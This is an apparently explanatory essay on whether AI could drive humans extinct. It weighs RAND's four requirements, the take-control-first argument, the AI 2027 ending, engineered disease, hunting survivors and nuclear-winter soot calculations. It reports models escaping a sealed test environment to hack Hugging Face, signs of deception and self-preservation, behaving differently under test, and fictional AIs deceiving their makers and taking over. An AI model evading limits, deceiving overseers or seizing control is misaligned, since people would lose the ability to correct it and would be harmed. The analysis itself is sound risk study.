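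The extra risk from a combination of disasters depends on whether the same people would survive each one. Suppose two disasters each kill 99.9% of people. If chance decides who survives each one, about 8,200 of today's 8.2 billion people are left, but if the same remote communities escape both, about 8.2 million are left. Isolation protects people from infection and keeps them away from likely military targets, so the true result would probably lie between these figures. Considering combinations affects the verdict on nuclear war most, because a war that could not cause extinction by itself might still contribute to it.

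The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Didn't Invent Existential Risk* (2026) makes the related point that AI in general changes the speed and scale of existing risks and how they interact. A study that examines mechanisms separately is poorly suited to measuring those interactions.

### What an AI would need

Across the three cases, Vermeer and colleagues identified four things that an AI would need in order to cause extinction:

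1. **The objective.** It would have to aim at human extinction.
2. **Physical control.** It would have to control the key systems that create the threat, such as launch systems or chemical plants.
3. **Independence from people.** It would have to keep working after the people who maintain it were dead, because the last survivors would not die without further action.
4. **Persuasion and concealment.** It would have to get humans to help, and hide what it was doing for long enough to succeed.

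They concluded that an AI lacking any one of these four would fail. This is encouraging, because blocking one requirement would be enough to prevent extinction. But Vermeer also thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to. The objective could also come from a person who wanted humanity dead.

The pseudonymous blogger arcaderhetoric argues in *Extinction Attacks* that an attempt at extinction would take many steps, giving people many chances to detect and stop it. The attacker also couldn't test the whole plan in advance, so a weapon meant to kill billions might kill far fewer. This supports RAND's view that extinction would be very hard to achieve, although an attack that fell short could still be the worst disaster in history.

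### Could it happen by accident, and would there be time to respond?

Vermeer and colleagues also concluded from their cases that none of the three outcomes could happen by accident, and that the threats would develop slowly enough for people to respond.

The claim about accidents is reasonable for the cases RAND studied. A nuclear war could start by mistake, but RAND doesn't expect one to kill everyone. RAND thinks producing heat-trapping gases on the necessary scale would have to be deliberate, because someone would have to hide it from human observers.

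That argument holds only if observers who saw the production could stop it. If people had already lost control, there would be no need to hide it, and an industry run without regard for its emissions might cause the same damage without any intent to kill. The report limits its claim about intent to "the three scenarios examined in this study". It doesn't show that AI could never cause extinction unintentionally, and Critch and Tsimerman's machine economy is a scenario in which it does.

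The claim about time applies best to heating, since building factories and producing hundreds of millions of tonnes of gas would take years. A pandemic could spread much faster, though it might still be slow to reach the last isolated communities. Even if extinction took a long time, that would help little if the early stages had already destroyed the governments and laboratories that would organise a response.

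People also have to notice the danger and agree to act. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, by another RAND team (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, July 2025), describes serious weaknesses in both. It found no consensus on which abilities could lead to a loss of control or which warning signs to watch for. Detection relies mostly on developers' own tests and monitoring, and models may behave differently in tests than in use. Companies' safety frameworks set no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. If an AI gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the problem, containment may not work.

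The two RAND reports can both be right, because people might have time to respond but lack the ability. Some American lawmakers want to provide part of that ability through the proposed Kill Switch Act, which would require the largest AI companies to have a way to disable their systems quickly.

A rapid cycle in which AI improves AI might also leave people much less time between the first signs of a dangerous system and its ability to act, though the physical stages of RAND's scenarios would take as long as before. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, shares the fear of such a cycle.

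### How close are the agents and robots of 2026?

Since RAND's study, the evidence on the four requirements has changed most in computer security. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a sealed test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, an online library of AI models. Klare (2026) writes in *How AI Could Kill Us All* that OpenAI had set the models to carry out complex cyberattacks as a test, and that the models launched multiple agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own.

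The incident is evidence that a model with an assigned goal can go beyond the limits people set for it. It is much weaker evidence for Klare's conclusion that advanced AI will pursue its own interests, because the models were attacking computer systems on OpenAI's instructions. It therefore bears on an AI's ability to get into systems where it doesn't belong, but hardly at all on whether an AI would adopt extinction as an objective. Axios reports that experts generally agree today's chatbots aren't plotting to end the world.

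On concealment, Somani and colleagues cite research that found warning signs of deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication in advanced models. These signs suggest an ability to deceive, but deceiving a tester during an experiment is much easier than hiding a chemical industry for years.

Physical control is further off. Breaking into a software library doesn't give an AI the use of a factory or a missile, but it may not need to break in if people give it access. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a RAND paper on national AI strategy, notes the enthusiasm for autonomous agents that might replace human workers. Every company that connects such an agent to its machinery makes the requirement for physical control slightly easier to meet.

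Independence from people looks hardest to achieve. Vermeer and colleagues expected that if enough people died, the infrastructure that AI relies on "would almost certainly shut down". To outlive humanity, an AI would need machines that could run mines, power stations and chip factories, and repair one another. A robot that does one job well in a building maintained by people falls far short of that. In July 2026, Jackson listed AI in robots among the capabilities that people expect the technology to deliver.

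The Existential Risk Observatory thinks that generally capable robots may not be far away, and that an AI could in any case hire or persuade humans to do physical work. Those humans could help start a catastrophe, but once they were dead, the AI would need another way to keep the power stations running.

According to Axios, the 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that current systems aren't capable of causing humanity to lose control. But Axios also describes dramatic gains over the past year in autonomy, cyber capability and the ability to speed up AI research. These are all gains in software. To cause extinction, an AI would also need to be able to survive without people, and there has been no comparable progress toward that. Robotics and automated industry may therefore be the best places to look for early warning of a direct attempt at extinction.

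### Control first, killing later

The Existential Risk Observatory's main objection to RAND would stand even if all three verdicts were right. It argues that Vermeer and colleagues tested the wrong plan. Those who seize power rarely kill everyone in the territory they want; they show enough strength to make resistance seem pointless, and the rest of the population submits. An AI could do the same and then, if it wanted to, cause extinction by any means and over any length of time. On this view, the likelihood of eventual extinction depends on how hard it is to take control, which is far easier than killing more than eight billion people who can still fight back.

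The Observatory's example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940. It killed about 1,150 people, and the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered. That is about one death for every 8,000 inhabitants, and the same ratio worldwide today would mean about a million deaths. An AI might also need less force than an army. The Observatory suggests an AI could manipulate what people believe through the media, or steal money and pay people to do what it needs.

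The comparison makes conquest look easier than it was. German troops had already been fighting in the Netherlands for four days, and the bombing worked because the Dutch had good reason to expect more of it. An AI without an army or some equivalent threat could not count on the same response. The occupation also ended after five years because outside armies defeated Germany. An AI would face the same danger if it controlled one country, but not if it controlled the whole world. The example supports the claim that a conqueror need not kill many people, but it doesn't show that control would be permanent.

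Many people who fear extinction from AI have this order of events in mind. An essay in Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) predicts that humanity will be "completely disempowered and go extinct", possibly quite quickly. But an AI in control might keep people alive because it found them useful, because its goals included their welfare, or because it had no reason to kill them.

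The chance of extinction by this route is the chance of losing control multiplied by the chance that extinction follows. If these were 10% and 20%, for example, the chance of extinction would be 2%. The Observatory argues that loss of control is easier than RAND's readers might think, but it doesn't estimate how likely extinction would be to follow.

Some critics reject the whole line of thought. ABC News quotes Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, as calling the arguments "sci-fi" that helps AI companies recruit. Companies may well benefit from such stories, but that doesn't affect whether an AI could take control.

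### What RAND's method can and cannot answer

A reader who commented on *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* accused the Observatory of moving the goalposts, since RAND had deliberately limited itself to techniques that could kill everyone. That is a fair defence of the study's scope, but a less fair one of its conclusion that AI would find it very hard to kill everyone, because an AI could also do so by taking control first.

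The table compares the two plans by showing how each of RAND's four requirements changes if the AI takes control before it tries to kill anyone.

| Requirement | Direct attack | After taking control |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Needed from the start | Still needed, unless people die as a side effect |
| Physical control | The AI must win it while people resist | The AI already has it |
| Independence from people | Needed before society collapses | Still needed, but the AI has time to build it |
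| Persuasion and concealment | Needed until people can no longer respond | Needed to gain control, much less so afterwards |

If an AI took control first, three of the requirements would be easier to meet, but gaining control would be just as hard. Control would also change the physical limits that RAND relied on. An AI that steals warheads is limited to those that exist now, but an AI that ran the world's factories could make more weapons. Isolated communities would be harder to protect from a ruler with unlimited time to search for them.

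RAND's method is still useful for testing the claim that a ruling AI could cause extinction "by any means". Anyone who makes that claim can be asked to name one such means and to explain what would keep the machines running afterwards. Another reader of the Observatory's post similarly asked for a concrete example. But the method can't determine whether an AI could take control. That depends on how people, companies and governments would behave under pressure and deception, which can't be counted the way warheads can. The Observatory concedes that its scenario is speculative and that calculation would do little to prove or disprove it.

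Moon has since co-written a paper that takes a different approach. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) derives three indicators of AI risk from mathematical models of populations and ecosystems. Such indicators might help track a gradual shift of influence from people to machines, which a study of weapons would miss, but the paper only illustrates the method.

The disagreement about control also affects what each side recommends. Vermeer opposes shutting down AI development as a precaution, arguing that this would make sense only if people cared little about AI's benefits. The Observatory considers it irresponsible to wait and see. Vermeer's argument depends on how to weigh AI's benefits against a small chance of extinction, which the study of killing mechanisms can't settle.

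Vermeer would instead reduce the number of nuclear weapons, restrict the most potent greenhouse gases, improve pandemic surveillance and invest in AI safety research. The first three would help against a direct attack no matter who started it, and would be worth having even if AI never became dangerous. They would do much less against an AI that already controlled factories, laboratories and the agencies that enforce the rules.

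## Must AI-driven harm pass through environmental damage?

Of the three mechanisms RAND studied, deliberate heating could most clearly kill everyone, and it works by ruining the human habitat. But in principle, an AI could cause extinction without damaging the environment. Disease, armed machines and the loss of essential supplies can all kill people while the climate, soil and air stay as they are. It is harder to say whether these direct means could kill the last few hundred thousand people. That depends mostly on whether any people or machines remain to search for them.

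### Engineered disease

An infection spreads through contact between people. Its reproduction number, R, is the average number of people each infected person infects. An outbreak grows while R is above 1 and shrinks when R falls below 1. In the simplest textbook model, where everyone mixes evenly, a disease with an initial R of 3 infects about 94% of people before the outbreak ends. Even if it killed everyone it infected, about 490 million people would be left. A more contagious disease would miss fewer people in this model, but real populations don't mix evenly. Islands, mountain villages and ships at sea have few outside contacts, and people there can cut those off once they hear of the outbreak. RAND therefore thought that extinction would require something to reach isolated communities after the first outbreak.

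Walsh ranked pandemics below nuclear war on the grounds that pathogens that spread easily tend to be less lethal. An early death lowers R, the number of people each patient infects, which is roughly the number infected per day multiplied by the number of days the patient stays infectious. Someone who infects one person every two days for ten days infects five people. If the disease kills that person after two days, the number drops to one and the outbreak stalls.

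This trade-off fails when death comes late. Untreated HIV kills almost everyone it infects, but only after years in which they can pass it on. The trade-off is also a tendency among naturally evolved diseases, so it might not hold for a designed one. RAND has studied how the United States could withstand three kinds of biological attack, and two of them show where the reassuring arguments are weak. In the "silent" scenario, much of the population is infected before anyone has visible symptoms, so people don't know to isolate. In the "saturating" scenario, the pathogen multiplies and persists in the environment, so avoiding other people may not be enough. Such a pathogen, like mirror bacteria, would be hard to classify as either a direct or an ecological pathway. But RAND compares severe future attacks to the worst plagues in history, such as the Black Death, all of which humanity survived.

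The evidence from 2025 and 2026 on how much AI adds to this danger consists mainly of precautions and expert judgement. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model would meaningfully help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent that July, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice do severe harm. In September 2026, ABC News reported that Anthropic had blocked a request for help with a research proposal to make a mosquito-borne virus progressively more harmful. Anthropic acknowledged that such work could also lead to better vaccines, which is partly why misuse is hard to recognise.

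*Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises in which 119 officials, analysts and specialists responded to a simulated accidental release of an AI-generated virus. Their recommendations depended partly on whether AI is a "force multiplier" for biological threats, making existing dangers somewhat worse, or a "game changer". Their top priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. Exercises like these show what informed people would want in a crisis, but they can't measure how much a model helps an attacker.

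None of this evidence bears directly on extinction. A model that helped a small group start a pandemic could contribute to millions of deaths, but the outbreak could cause extinction only if it also reached the people who had isolated themselves.

### Armed machines and the loss of supplies

Isolation protects people less against weapons, because an attacker can send them to a particular place. Critch and Tsimerman imagine a war between fleets of tens of millions of drones, which keep fighting even as the people of the warring nations die out. The countries have also automated their mines, factories and farms, so they trade less and have less to lose from war. But nobody has ordered the drones to search for fishing villages that belong to neither side, and a war can kill a great many people without anyone trying to find the rest.

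A deliberate search would take many machines, so industrial capacity matters. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2025 paper on the consequences of rapid AI progress, points out that if the world's industrial base became orders of magnitude larger, nuclear arsenals could grow by a similar factor. The same reasoning applies to drones.

An attacker could also cut people off from food, power and medicine. Hunger can kill through an ecological pathway, as when crops fail under a darkened sky, or through a direct one, as when the harvest is good but the grain stays in silos because trains, payment systems and power stations have stopped.

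*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report in RAND's series of exercises, tested how a government might respond to such an attack. In four runs, participants played senior American security officials facing a massive cyberattack. About a week into the scenario, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were behind it and spreading through the world's digital infrastructure. Many participants thought that current capabilities would be insufficient and that an effective response might be nearly impossible once rogue agents had spread so far. They wanted secure communications and backup systems for critical infrastructure. They also needed to know quickly who was responsible, because the right response to China was incompatible with the right response to a rogue AI.

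The scenario assumed that the agents had already spread, so the exercises provide little evidence about how likely that is. Each exercise also lasted only two hours, and a government's difficulties in the first weeks are weak evidence of how many people would be alive ten years later. The deaths would be concentrated in cities and among people who depend on hospitals, while families who grow their own food and have never had reliable electricity would lose much less.

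Those families are often the ones who would also escape a pandemic, because they live in remote, self-sufficient communities. An attacker who combined disease with the loss of supplies would therefore kill fewer people than the separate death rates suggest. Armed force is the only direct means that can be aimed at these communities specifically.

### How AI 2027 ends

The most widely discussed account of a direct pathway is one ending of AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In this ending, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, keeps using an AI system despite signs that it is working against its makers. The system designs a successor that is loyal to it. Politicians and generals come to depend on the successor's advice, and robot factories fill special economic zones with few regulations. By the end of 2028, the factories are making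 a million robots a month. The United States and China then agree to replace their rival systems with a shared one, Consensus-1, which both governments believe will serve humanity.

By early 2030 the robot economy has filled the zones and large parts of the ocean, and it is growing too fast to avoid pollution. Consensus-1 gets permission to expand into areas where people live. For about three months it covers prairies and ice caps with factories and solar panels, until it finds the remaining humans too much of an obstacle. Engineered diseases, which have already spread unnoticed, then kill most people within hours, and drones kill the few survivors, such as people in bunkers and sailors on submarines. By 2035 the machines have remade the Earth's surface, and animals and plants survive only as genomes and brain scans in a memory bank.

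In this scenario, disease kills most people and armed force kills the rest. There is plenty of environmental damage, but the attack would have worked just as well if the factories had been perfectly clean. The environment matters because it supplies the motive. Consensus-1 wants people's land for its industry, and it kills them directly instead of waiting for its expansion to kill them.

The attack takes up a few lines of a long story because Consensus-1 already has everything RAND said an AI would need. It controls the machines, doesn't depend on people to maintain them, and has persuaded governments to trust it. The scenario's most demanding assumptions are about how it reached that position. AI 2027 compares predicting the strategy of such a capable AI to predicting the moves of a much better chess player, and its writers say they aren't particularly attached to this version of events.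 The ending describes a complete route to extinction in which ecological collapse plays no part, but it doesn't show that the route is likely.

### Would people have defences?

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thinks the ending is too easy for the AI. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) objects that the leading AI gains enormous powers while everyone else's ability to defend themselves hardly changes, even though medicine in the story has cured most diseases by 2029. Buterin suggests that cleaner indoor air could cut the transmission of airborne diseases by a factor of 4, immediate warnings to infected people by a factor of 3, and stronger immune defences by a factor of 1.5, which together make a factor of 18. In a population without immunity, a person with measles, one of the most contagious diseases known, is usually estimated to infect 12 to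 18 others, so an 18-fold cut would bring that number down to 1 or below. Constant monitoring for unfamiliar viruses would also make it hard for a disease to infect the world unnoticed.

The three factors are rough guesses, and multiplying them assumes that each measure works as well in combination as it does alone. Buterin claims only that a high chance of even partial failure might deter an AI that already has a strong position to lose. He doesn't claim that people would win, and he expects a biological war with an AI to be extremely dangerous regardless. Deterrence requires local authorities whom the AI doesn't control, defences it can't immediately hack, and a public it hasn't persuaded to do without protection.

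Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, concedes that real events would probably be less clean than the scenario, which was kept short and simple, and can imagine "a messy war" instead of a single decisive strike. But in this ending every leading AI is misaligned, so Kokotajlo asks who would build the defences. The AIs could fund many impressive safety projects while neglecting the few that would stop them, and people would struggle to tell this from an ordinary difference in priorities. Tom Davidson, another participant in the discussion, is more hopeful. If employees asked human experts for their best defensive ideas and found that the AI had left out a good one, the omission would be evidence against the AI. Davidson also doubts that a six-month lead would be decisive when robots and factories take years to build.

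The disagreement is largely about whether anyone independent and capable would remain. With several well-matched AI developers and at least one trustworthy system, Buterin's defences look feasible and a clean extermination looks unlikely. In AI 2027, there is nobody to install those defences. A messy war would also leave many more people alive than that scenario does, in places that are hard to find. Those survivors are the main reason to think that extinction might require environmental damage.

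### Reaching the last survivors

AISafety.info's *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* quotes a participant in the 2022 forecasting tournament who thought the most common argument there against extinction was perhaps the difficulty of killing all but 5,000 people. Forecasters pointed to the large populations living in remote and harsh places. An AI might not bother to kill them, because they would pose no threat unless they began to rebuild civilisation.

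If that is right, the case for ecological collapse as a pathway to extinction is fairly strong. Disease spreads through contact, weapons have to be aimed at a target, and cutting off supplies harms only the people who rely on them. Some people will escape all three, but everyone breathes the same atmosphere and depends on a climate in which something edible can grow. Environmental damage could therefore kill those who had survived disease or war.

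But damage that reaches everyone doesn't necessarily kill everyone. People live in deserts, in the Arctic and in the wet tropics, and a change that ruins one of these places may leave another tolerable. Sienicki and Sienicki note that people's circumstances also differ, so some may be able to adapt even after severe disruption. RAND expected people to survive ordinary warming and probably a nuclear winter. An ecological catastrophe would have to be extreme to cause human extinction.

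The argument also leaves out one of the five endgames listed by Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, in which someone or something seeks out the survivors. Suppose a disease kills 99.99% of people, leaving 820,000, and machines then find and kill half of those remaining each year. Ignoring births, fewer than one person would be left after 20 years. If the machines killed only 10% a year and the surviving population grew by 2% a year, reaching that point would take about 160 years. An AI that had already taken control could wait, as the Existential Risk Observatory stressed in its reply to RAND.

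Assuming a constant success rate overstates how many people the machines would find, since the last people alive would presumably be the best hidden. Extinction would follow only if the machines kept finding people faster than the survivors could have children. A small group that never lit a fire in the open might escape for generations, though it would be easier to find if it grew. The number of machines might not be a serious obstacle. At the rate AI 2027 gives for the end of 2028, one year's production would supply about 15 robots for each of the 820,000 survivors.

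Such a search requires machines that can keep running without people, and an AI with a motive to carry it out. The AI might want everyone dead, or fear that people would one day build a rival. If it only wanted resources, it might see no reason to hunt down a few thousand herders.

An AI that was indifferent to the herders might still kill them. AISafety.info responds to the forecasters that a growing machine industry would eventually affect remote populations even if it wasn't aimed at them. This is a serious answer, but it partly supports the case for ecological collapse, because if nobody is hunting the survivors, AI would most plausibly kill them by changing the land, air and climate.

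Environmental damage matters for a different reason when the attacker cannot outlive its victims, as is true of any human who used AI to start a catastrophe and any AI that still relied on human technicians. Neither could hunt survivors for decades, so whatever killed the last people would have to continue without the attacker. A lasting change to the atmosphere would do that, and so might a pathogen that persisted in the environment or a collapse so deep that an unrelated disaster killed the survivors centuries later.

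### Would an AI damage its own supplies?

An AI that plans to keep running has reasons to avoid some kinds of environmental damage. Smoke that darkened the sky would cut the output of solar panels, which power much of the industry in AI 2027, and higher temperatures would make computers harder to cool. A war that burned cities would also destroy factories and cables, while a disease would leave all of the equipment intact.

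An AI that still needed people to run its equipment would harm itself by driving humanity extinct. Once it no longer needed them, it could choose the method that did the least damage to its own machines. This favours direct methods, and it is the best reason to doubt that an AI planning for the long term would use ecological collapse as a weapon.

But machines can tolerate many conditions that people can't. In Critch and Tsimerman's story of a machine economy, some regions become toxic to humans, which doesn't affect the robots. AISafety.info suggests that an AI might cover the planet with infrastructure and scorch it with waste heat, or cool its surroundings almost to absolute zero because computing is more efficient in the cold. An AI's self-interest therefore rules out only damage that also harms machines.

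It also restrains only those who care about what happens afterwards. A person who wanted humanity dead might accept dying as well. In *Would "artificial superintelligence" lead to the end of life on Earth?*, Émile Torres (2022), a philosopher who studies human extinction, imagines an AI whose only instruction is to establish world peace. It might launch every nuclear weapon to destroy the biosphere, since with no people there could be no war. Such an AI would have no use for its power stations after succeeding. RAND, however, thinks the weapons would not be enough.

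### Chosen means, side effect or absent

These cases suggest that environmental damage could relate to an extinction in three ways. It could be the means, if an attacker ruins the habitat to kill people. It could be a side effect, if people die from damage that a person or machine caused while pursuing another goal. Or it could play no part in the deaths, even if a great deal of damage happens at the same time or later.

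| Role of environmental damage | Example | Does anyone have to intend extinction? | Must the machines outlive people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen means | RAND's heat-trapping gases | Yes | No, if the damage lasts |
| Side effect | Critch and Tsimerman's machine economy | No | Yes, if the damage depends on continued industry |
| Absent | The ending of AI 2027 | Almost certainly, to reach the last survivors | Yes, if the search takes a long time |

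A simple test for assigning a scenario to a row is whether everyone would still die without the environmental damage. Everyone would still die in AI 2027. In Critch and Tsimerman's machine economy, most people starve because machines have taken over the farmland, so many would survive if the farms remained.

*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, is a rare attempt to put numbers on something close to these roles. It assumes that misaligned AI has taken over, and puts the chance of literal human extinction at about 25%. Industrial expansion accounts for about 15 percentage points of this, killing during the takeover for about 5, and an active wish to kill people for about 4. On these figures, about 60% of the extinction risk given a takeover comes from industrial expansion and about 40% from deliberate killing.

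The 60% figure is an upper limit for the side-effect role, because the industrial category also includes direct killing with an industrial motive, where machines kill people who are slightly in the way, as in AI 2027. The author calls the notes "pretty low-effort", and the result depends heavily on a guess that there is an 85% chance the AI would have at least a small motivation to keep people alive. One commenter put the chance that it would care even a little at no more than 10% to 15%, which would make death by industrial expansion much more likely. The notes therefore suggest that ecological side effects could be the largest route to extinction after a takeover, but that a substantial share of the risk comes from routes that don't depend on them.

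### Is ecological collapse necessary?

AI could in principle cause human extinction without ecological collapse. One coherent example is enough to show this, such as an AI that combines disease with a patient search for survivors. The scenario in AI 2027 may be improbable, but its final stage does not depend on the climate or on failing ecosystems.

A weaker version of the claim is easier to defend. No AI in 2026 can keep running without people, so none could spend decades hunting survivors. For a catastrophe involving today's systems to kill everyone, something would have to keep killing after the attackers and their machines had stopped. Environmental damage is an obvious candidate, but a persistent pathogen or a failed recovery might also kill the remaining survivors. This argument applies only while machines depend on people.

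Ecological collapse isn't sufficient for extinction either. Whether it killed everyone would depend on how long the damage lasted and whether any place stayed habitable. Someone who believed every route to extinction ran through the environment would also look for warnings in the wrong places. Temperature records and satellite images of farmland wouldn't show a disease spreading without symptoms.

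### Torres's claim about all life

Torres makes a similar-sounding but different claim, that "the risk posed by artificial superintelligence is an environmental risk", because the arguments for expecting it to kill humans also imply that it could destroy the whole biosphere. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources, so an AI told to cure cancer might turn the entire planet into research laboratories, which would be as bad for whales as for people. Torres therefore called for a movement like the climate protest group Extinction Rebellion to campaign against such systems.

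This claim is about who would be harmed, whereas the claim that ecological collapse is necessary is about how people would die. AI 2027 fits the first claim but contradicts the second, because in its scenario Consensus-1 kills people directly and the living world is gone within five years.

An environmental catastrophe could also occur without human extinction. Redwood Research points out that an AI with only a slight concern for people might boil the oceans and destroy the biosphere while keeping humans alive in a shelter. Conversely, a disease that infected only humans, released by a person who wanted humanity gone, would cause extinction without an environmental catastrophe. Many wild species would probably do better without people, although the animals and crops that depend on farmers would not.

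Torres's argument is strongest for a superintelligence that needs ever more matter and energy and that nobody can stop. Its growth would threaten every species, and Torres is right that people who care about the natural world have as much reason to worry about it as people who care only about humans. The argument applies much less to terrorists using AI or a war between automated armies, where the harm to other species would depend on the weapons used. Even for a superintelligence, the claim that it could destroy the biosphere is easier to defend than the claim that it would, since it might value living things or need so little of the Earth that most of them survived.

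## How do climate models get from burning cities to nuclear winter?

Nuclear winter is the cooling and darkening of the planet by soot from cities burned in a nuclear war. It is the most closely studied kind of environmental damage that might reach people whom direct attacks miss. Its severity would depend on how much soot the fires produced, how high it rose and how long it stayed aloft.

Height matters because rain washes smoke out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks. The stratosphere, which begins at an altitude of around 12 km, is above the rain, so soot that gets there can stay for years. Researchers express the soot injection, the mass of soot that reaches the upper atmosphere, in teragrams (Tg), or millions of tonnes.

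### From TTAPS to modern climate models

In 1982 the chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks suggested that forests set alight in a nuclear war would burn for weeks and fill the lower atmosphere with smoke. A year later Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan (TTAPS) turned to cities, which hold much more fuel per hectare than forests. Their main case was a war with the explosive power of 5 billion tonnes of TNT. They predicted such a large fall in temperature that they called it a nuclear winter.

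The TTAPS model had only one dimension, height. It left out winds and spread the smoke instantly and evenly over the Northern Hemisphere. Soviet researchers ran the first three-dimensional simulation the same year and found that the continents would still cool greatly, although the oceans would moderate the cooling. In 1985 another group found that sunlight could heat smoke enough to lift it into the stratosphere before rain removed it. *Climate and Smoke*, a 1990 review by the TTAPS scientists, reported that three-dimensional models gave an average midsummer cooling of 10 to 20°C on land in the northern mid-latitudes.

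Research then slowed until 2007, when Toon, Turco and others took it up again with Alan Robock, a climate scientist at Rutgers University. The world had about a third as many warheads as at the 1986 peak, but more countries had them. Climate models could now simulate the ocean together with the atmosphere, and some extended high enough into the atmosphere to track the smoke.

### How much soot would the fires make?

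The flash of heat from a nuclear explosion can ignite materials kilometres away. The blast wave that follows can blow out some of these fires, but it also starts others by wrecking buildings. If there is enough fuel, the fires may merge into a firestorm, in which a whole district burns at once and the rising hot air draws in more air from all sides.

Toon, Turco and colleagues (2007), in *Atmospheric effects and societal consequences of regional scale nuclear conflicts*, estimated the soot by multiplying a series of factors. In simplified form, the equation is:

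M = N × A × L × S × R

M is the mass of soot left after rain from the fire clouds washes some of it out. The table explains the other terms and gives the values for 50 weapons of 15 kilotons, each about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, exploding over cities in India.

| Term | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| N | Number of explosions over cities | 50 |
| A | Area that each explosion burns | 13 km² |
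| L | Fuel burned per unit of area | 350,000 tonnes per km² |
| S | Soot made per tonne of fuel | 0.02 tonnes |
| R | Share of the soot that escapes the rain | 0.8 |

The fires burn 650 km² and consume about 228 million tonnes of fuel, producing about 4.6 million tonnes of soot. Rain washes some of it out, leaving 3.6 million tonnes, or 3.6 Tg. The same calculation for 50 weapons on Pakistan gives 2.9 Tg, because the fuel is less dense there. If each country hit the other with 50 weapons, the war would therefore leave about 6.5 Tg of soot in the air. Most later simulations of this war use a round 5 Tg.

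The values in the table vary in quality. The burned area comes from a single case, Hiroshima. For the fuel, Toon and colleagues had no survey of Indian cities, so they multiplied the local population density by 11 tonnes per person. They calculated that figure by dividing the wood, oil, plastic and asphalt roofing in the developed world around 1980 by its population. The soot factor is an average over these materials. Wood makes up 83% of the fuel by mass, but only about 1% of it becomes soot, compared with 6% to 10% of the other materials. The other materials therefore supply about 60% of the soot, so a city's stores of oil and plastic can matter more than its timber.

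Errors in the terms multiply because the terms are multiplied together. If the true values of A, L, S and R were each half of those in the table, the Indian cities would produce 0.23 Tg of soot instead of 3.6 Tg, a sixteenth as much. Errors in the other direction couldn't be quite as large, since R cannot exceed 1. Doubling A, L and S and raising R to 1 would multiply the soot by 10.

The worst case is that all four errors are in the same direction. If the errors were independent, some would usually cancel, and the combined error would typically be about a factor of four. But Toon and colleagues describe two of their assumptions, that all the fuel burns and that so little soot rains out, as upper limits. They also thought cities in developing countries might hold only a third to a half as much fuel per person, but left this adjustment out of their totals. Other researchers dispute several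 of the values.

For a war between the United States and Russia, Toon and others assumed 4,400 explosions of 100 kilotons each and estimated 180 Tg of soot. That is about 41,000 tonnes per weapon, compared with 73,000 tonnes in the Indian example, although each weapon is nearly seven times as powerful. The yield of soot per weapon is lower because there are too few dense city centres for so many weapons, and because large explosions also burn thinly built suburbs. The amount of soot therefore depends much more on what burns than on the total explosive power.

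### How does soot rise, and what brings it down?

Smoke first rises in a tall column of air heated by the fire. Toon and colleagues calculate that the fires in Hiroshima released more than 1,000 times as much heat as the explosion itself, over several hours. They concluded that fires of this size would usually carry smoke into the upper part of the troposphere, the layer where weather occurs, and would reach the stratosphere only if they were several kilometres in radius. Most simulations therefore start with the soot spread between altitudes of about 9 and 13 km.

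Soot is black, so it absorbs sunlight and warms the air around it, and the warm air rises and carries the soot higher. This self-lofting is the main reason that soot from cities could affect the climate for years. Volcanic particles mostly reflect sunlight, so they rise very little this way.

Once the soot is high in the stratosphere, winds spread it around the world. The particles collide and stick together, and the larger clumps fall faster. Rain removes the soot once it sinks back into the lower atmosphere. Modellers describe how quickly the soot disappears by its e-folding time, the time it takes to shrink to about 37% of its starting mass. With an e-folding time of 4.6 years, 150 Tg of soot would shrink to about 17 Tg after ten years.

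The dimming depends on the soot's optical depth, τ. The share of a vertical beam of light that passes straight through the soot is e^(−τ). Toon and colleagues calculate that 5 Tg spread over the whole globe has an optical depth of about 0.07, which removes about 7% of the beam. Thirty times as much soot, 150 Tg, would have an optical depth of about 2.1 and remove 88%. The first few teragrams therefore block more light per tonne than later ones, which have less light left to block. Sunlight at the ground falls by less than these percentages, because some of the scattered light still reaches the ground and the soot is never spread perfectly evenly.

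### What happens after 150 Tg?

Coupe, Bardeen and colleagues (2019), in *Nuclear Winter Responses to Nuclear War Between the United States and Russia*, compared how two climate models simulate this case. One was ModelE, from NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, which Robock and others had used for the same war in 2007. The other was WACCM4, a newer model that divides the atmosphere into 66 layers up to an altitude of 140 km, while ModelE uses 23 layers up to 80 km.

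In both models, 150 Tg of soot entered the air over the United States and Russia during one week in mid-May. The particles had a fixed radius of 0.1 micrometres in ModelE, but in WACCM4 they could clump together, and their average radius grew to more than 1 micrometre within two years. Rain could remove soot from the start in WACCM4, but only after the first day in ModelE.

In WACCM4 the soot covered most of the Northern Hemisphere after a week and reached the Southern Hemisphere after two. Some of it rose to about 80 km. Over the first six months, sunlight at the ground averaged 30% to 40% of its normal level in both models. It stayed below 40% for three years in WACCM4 and took about ten years to return to normal.

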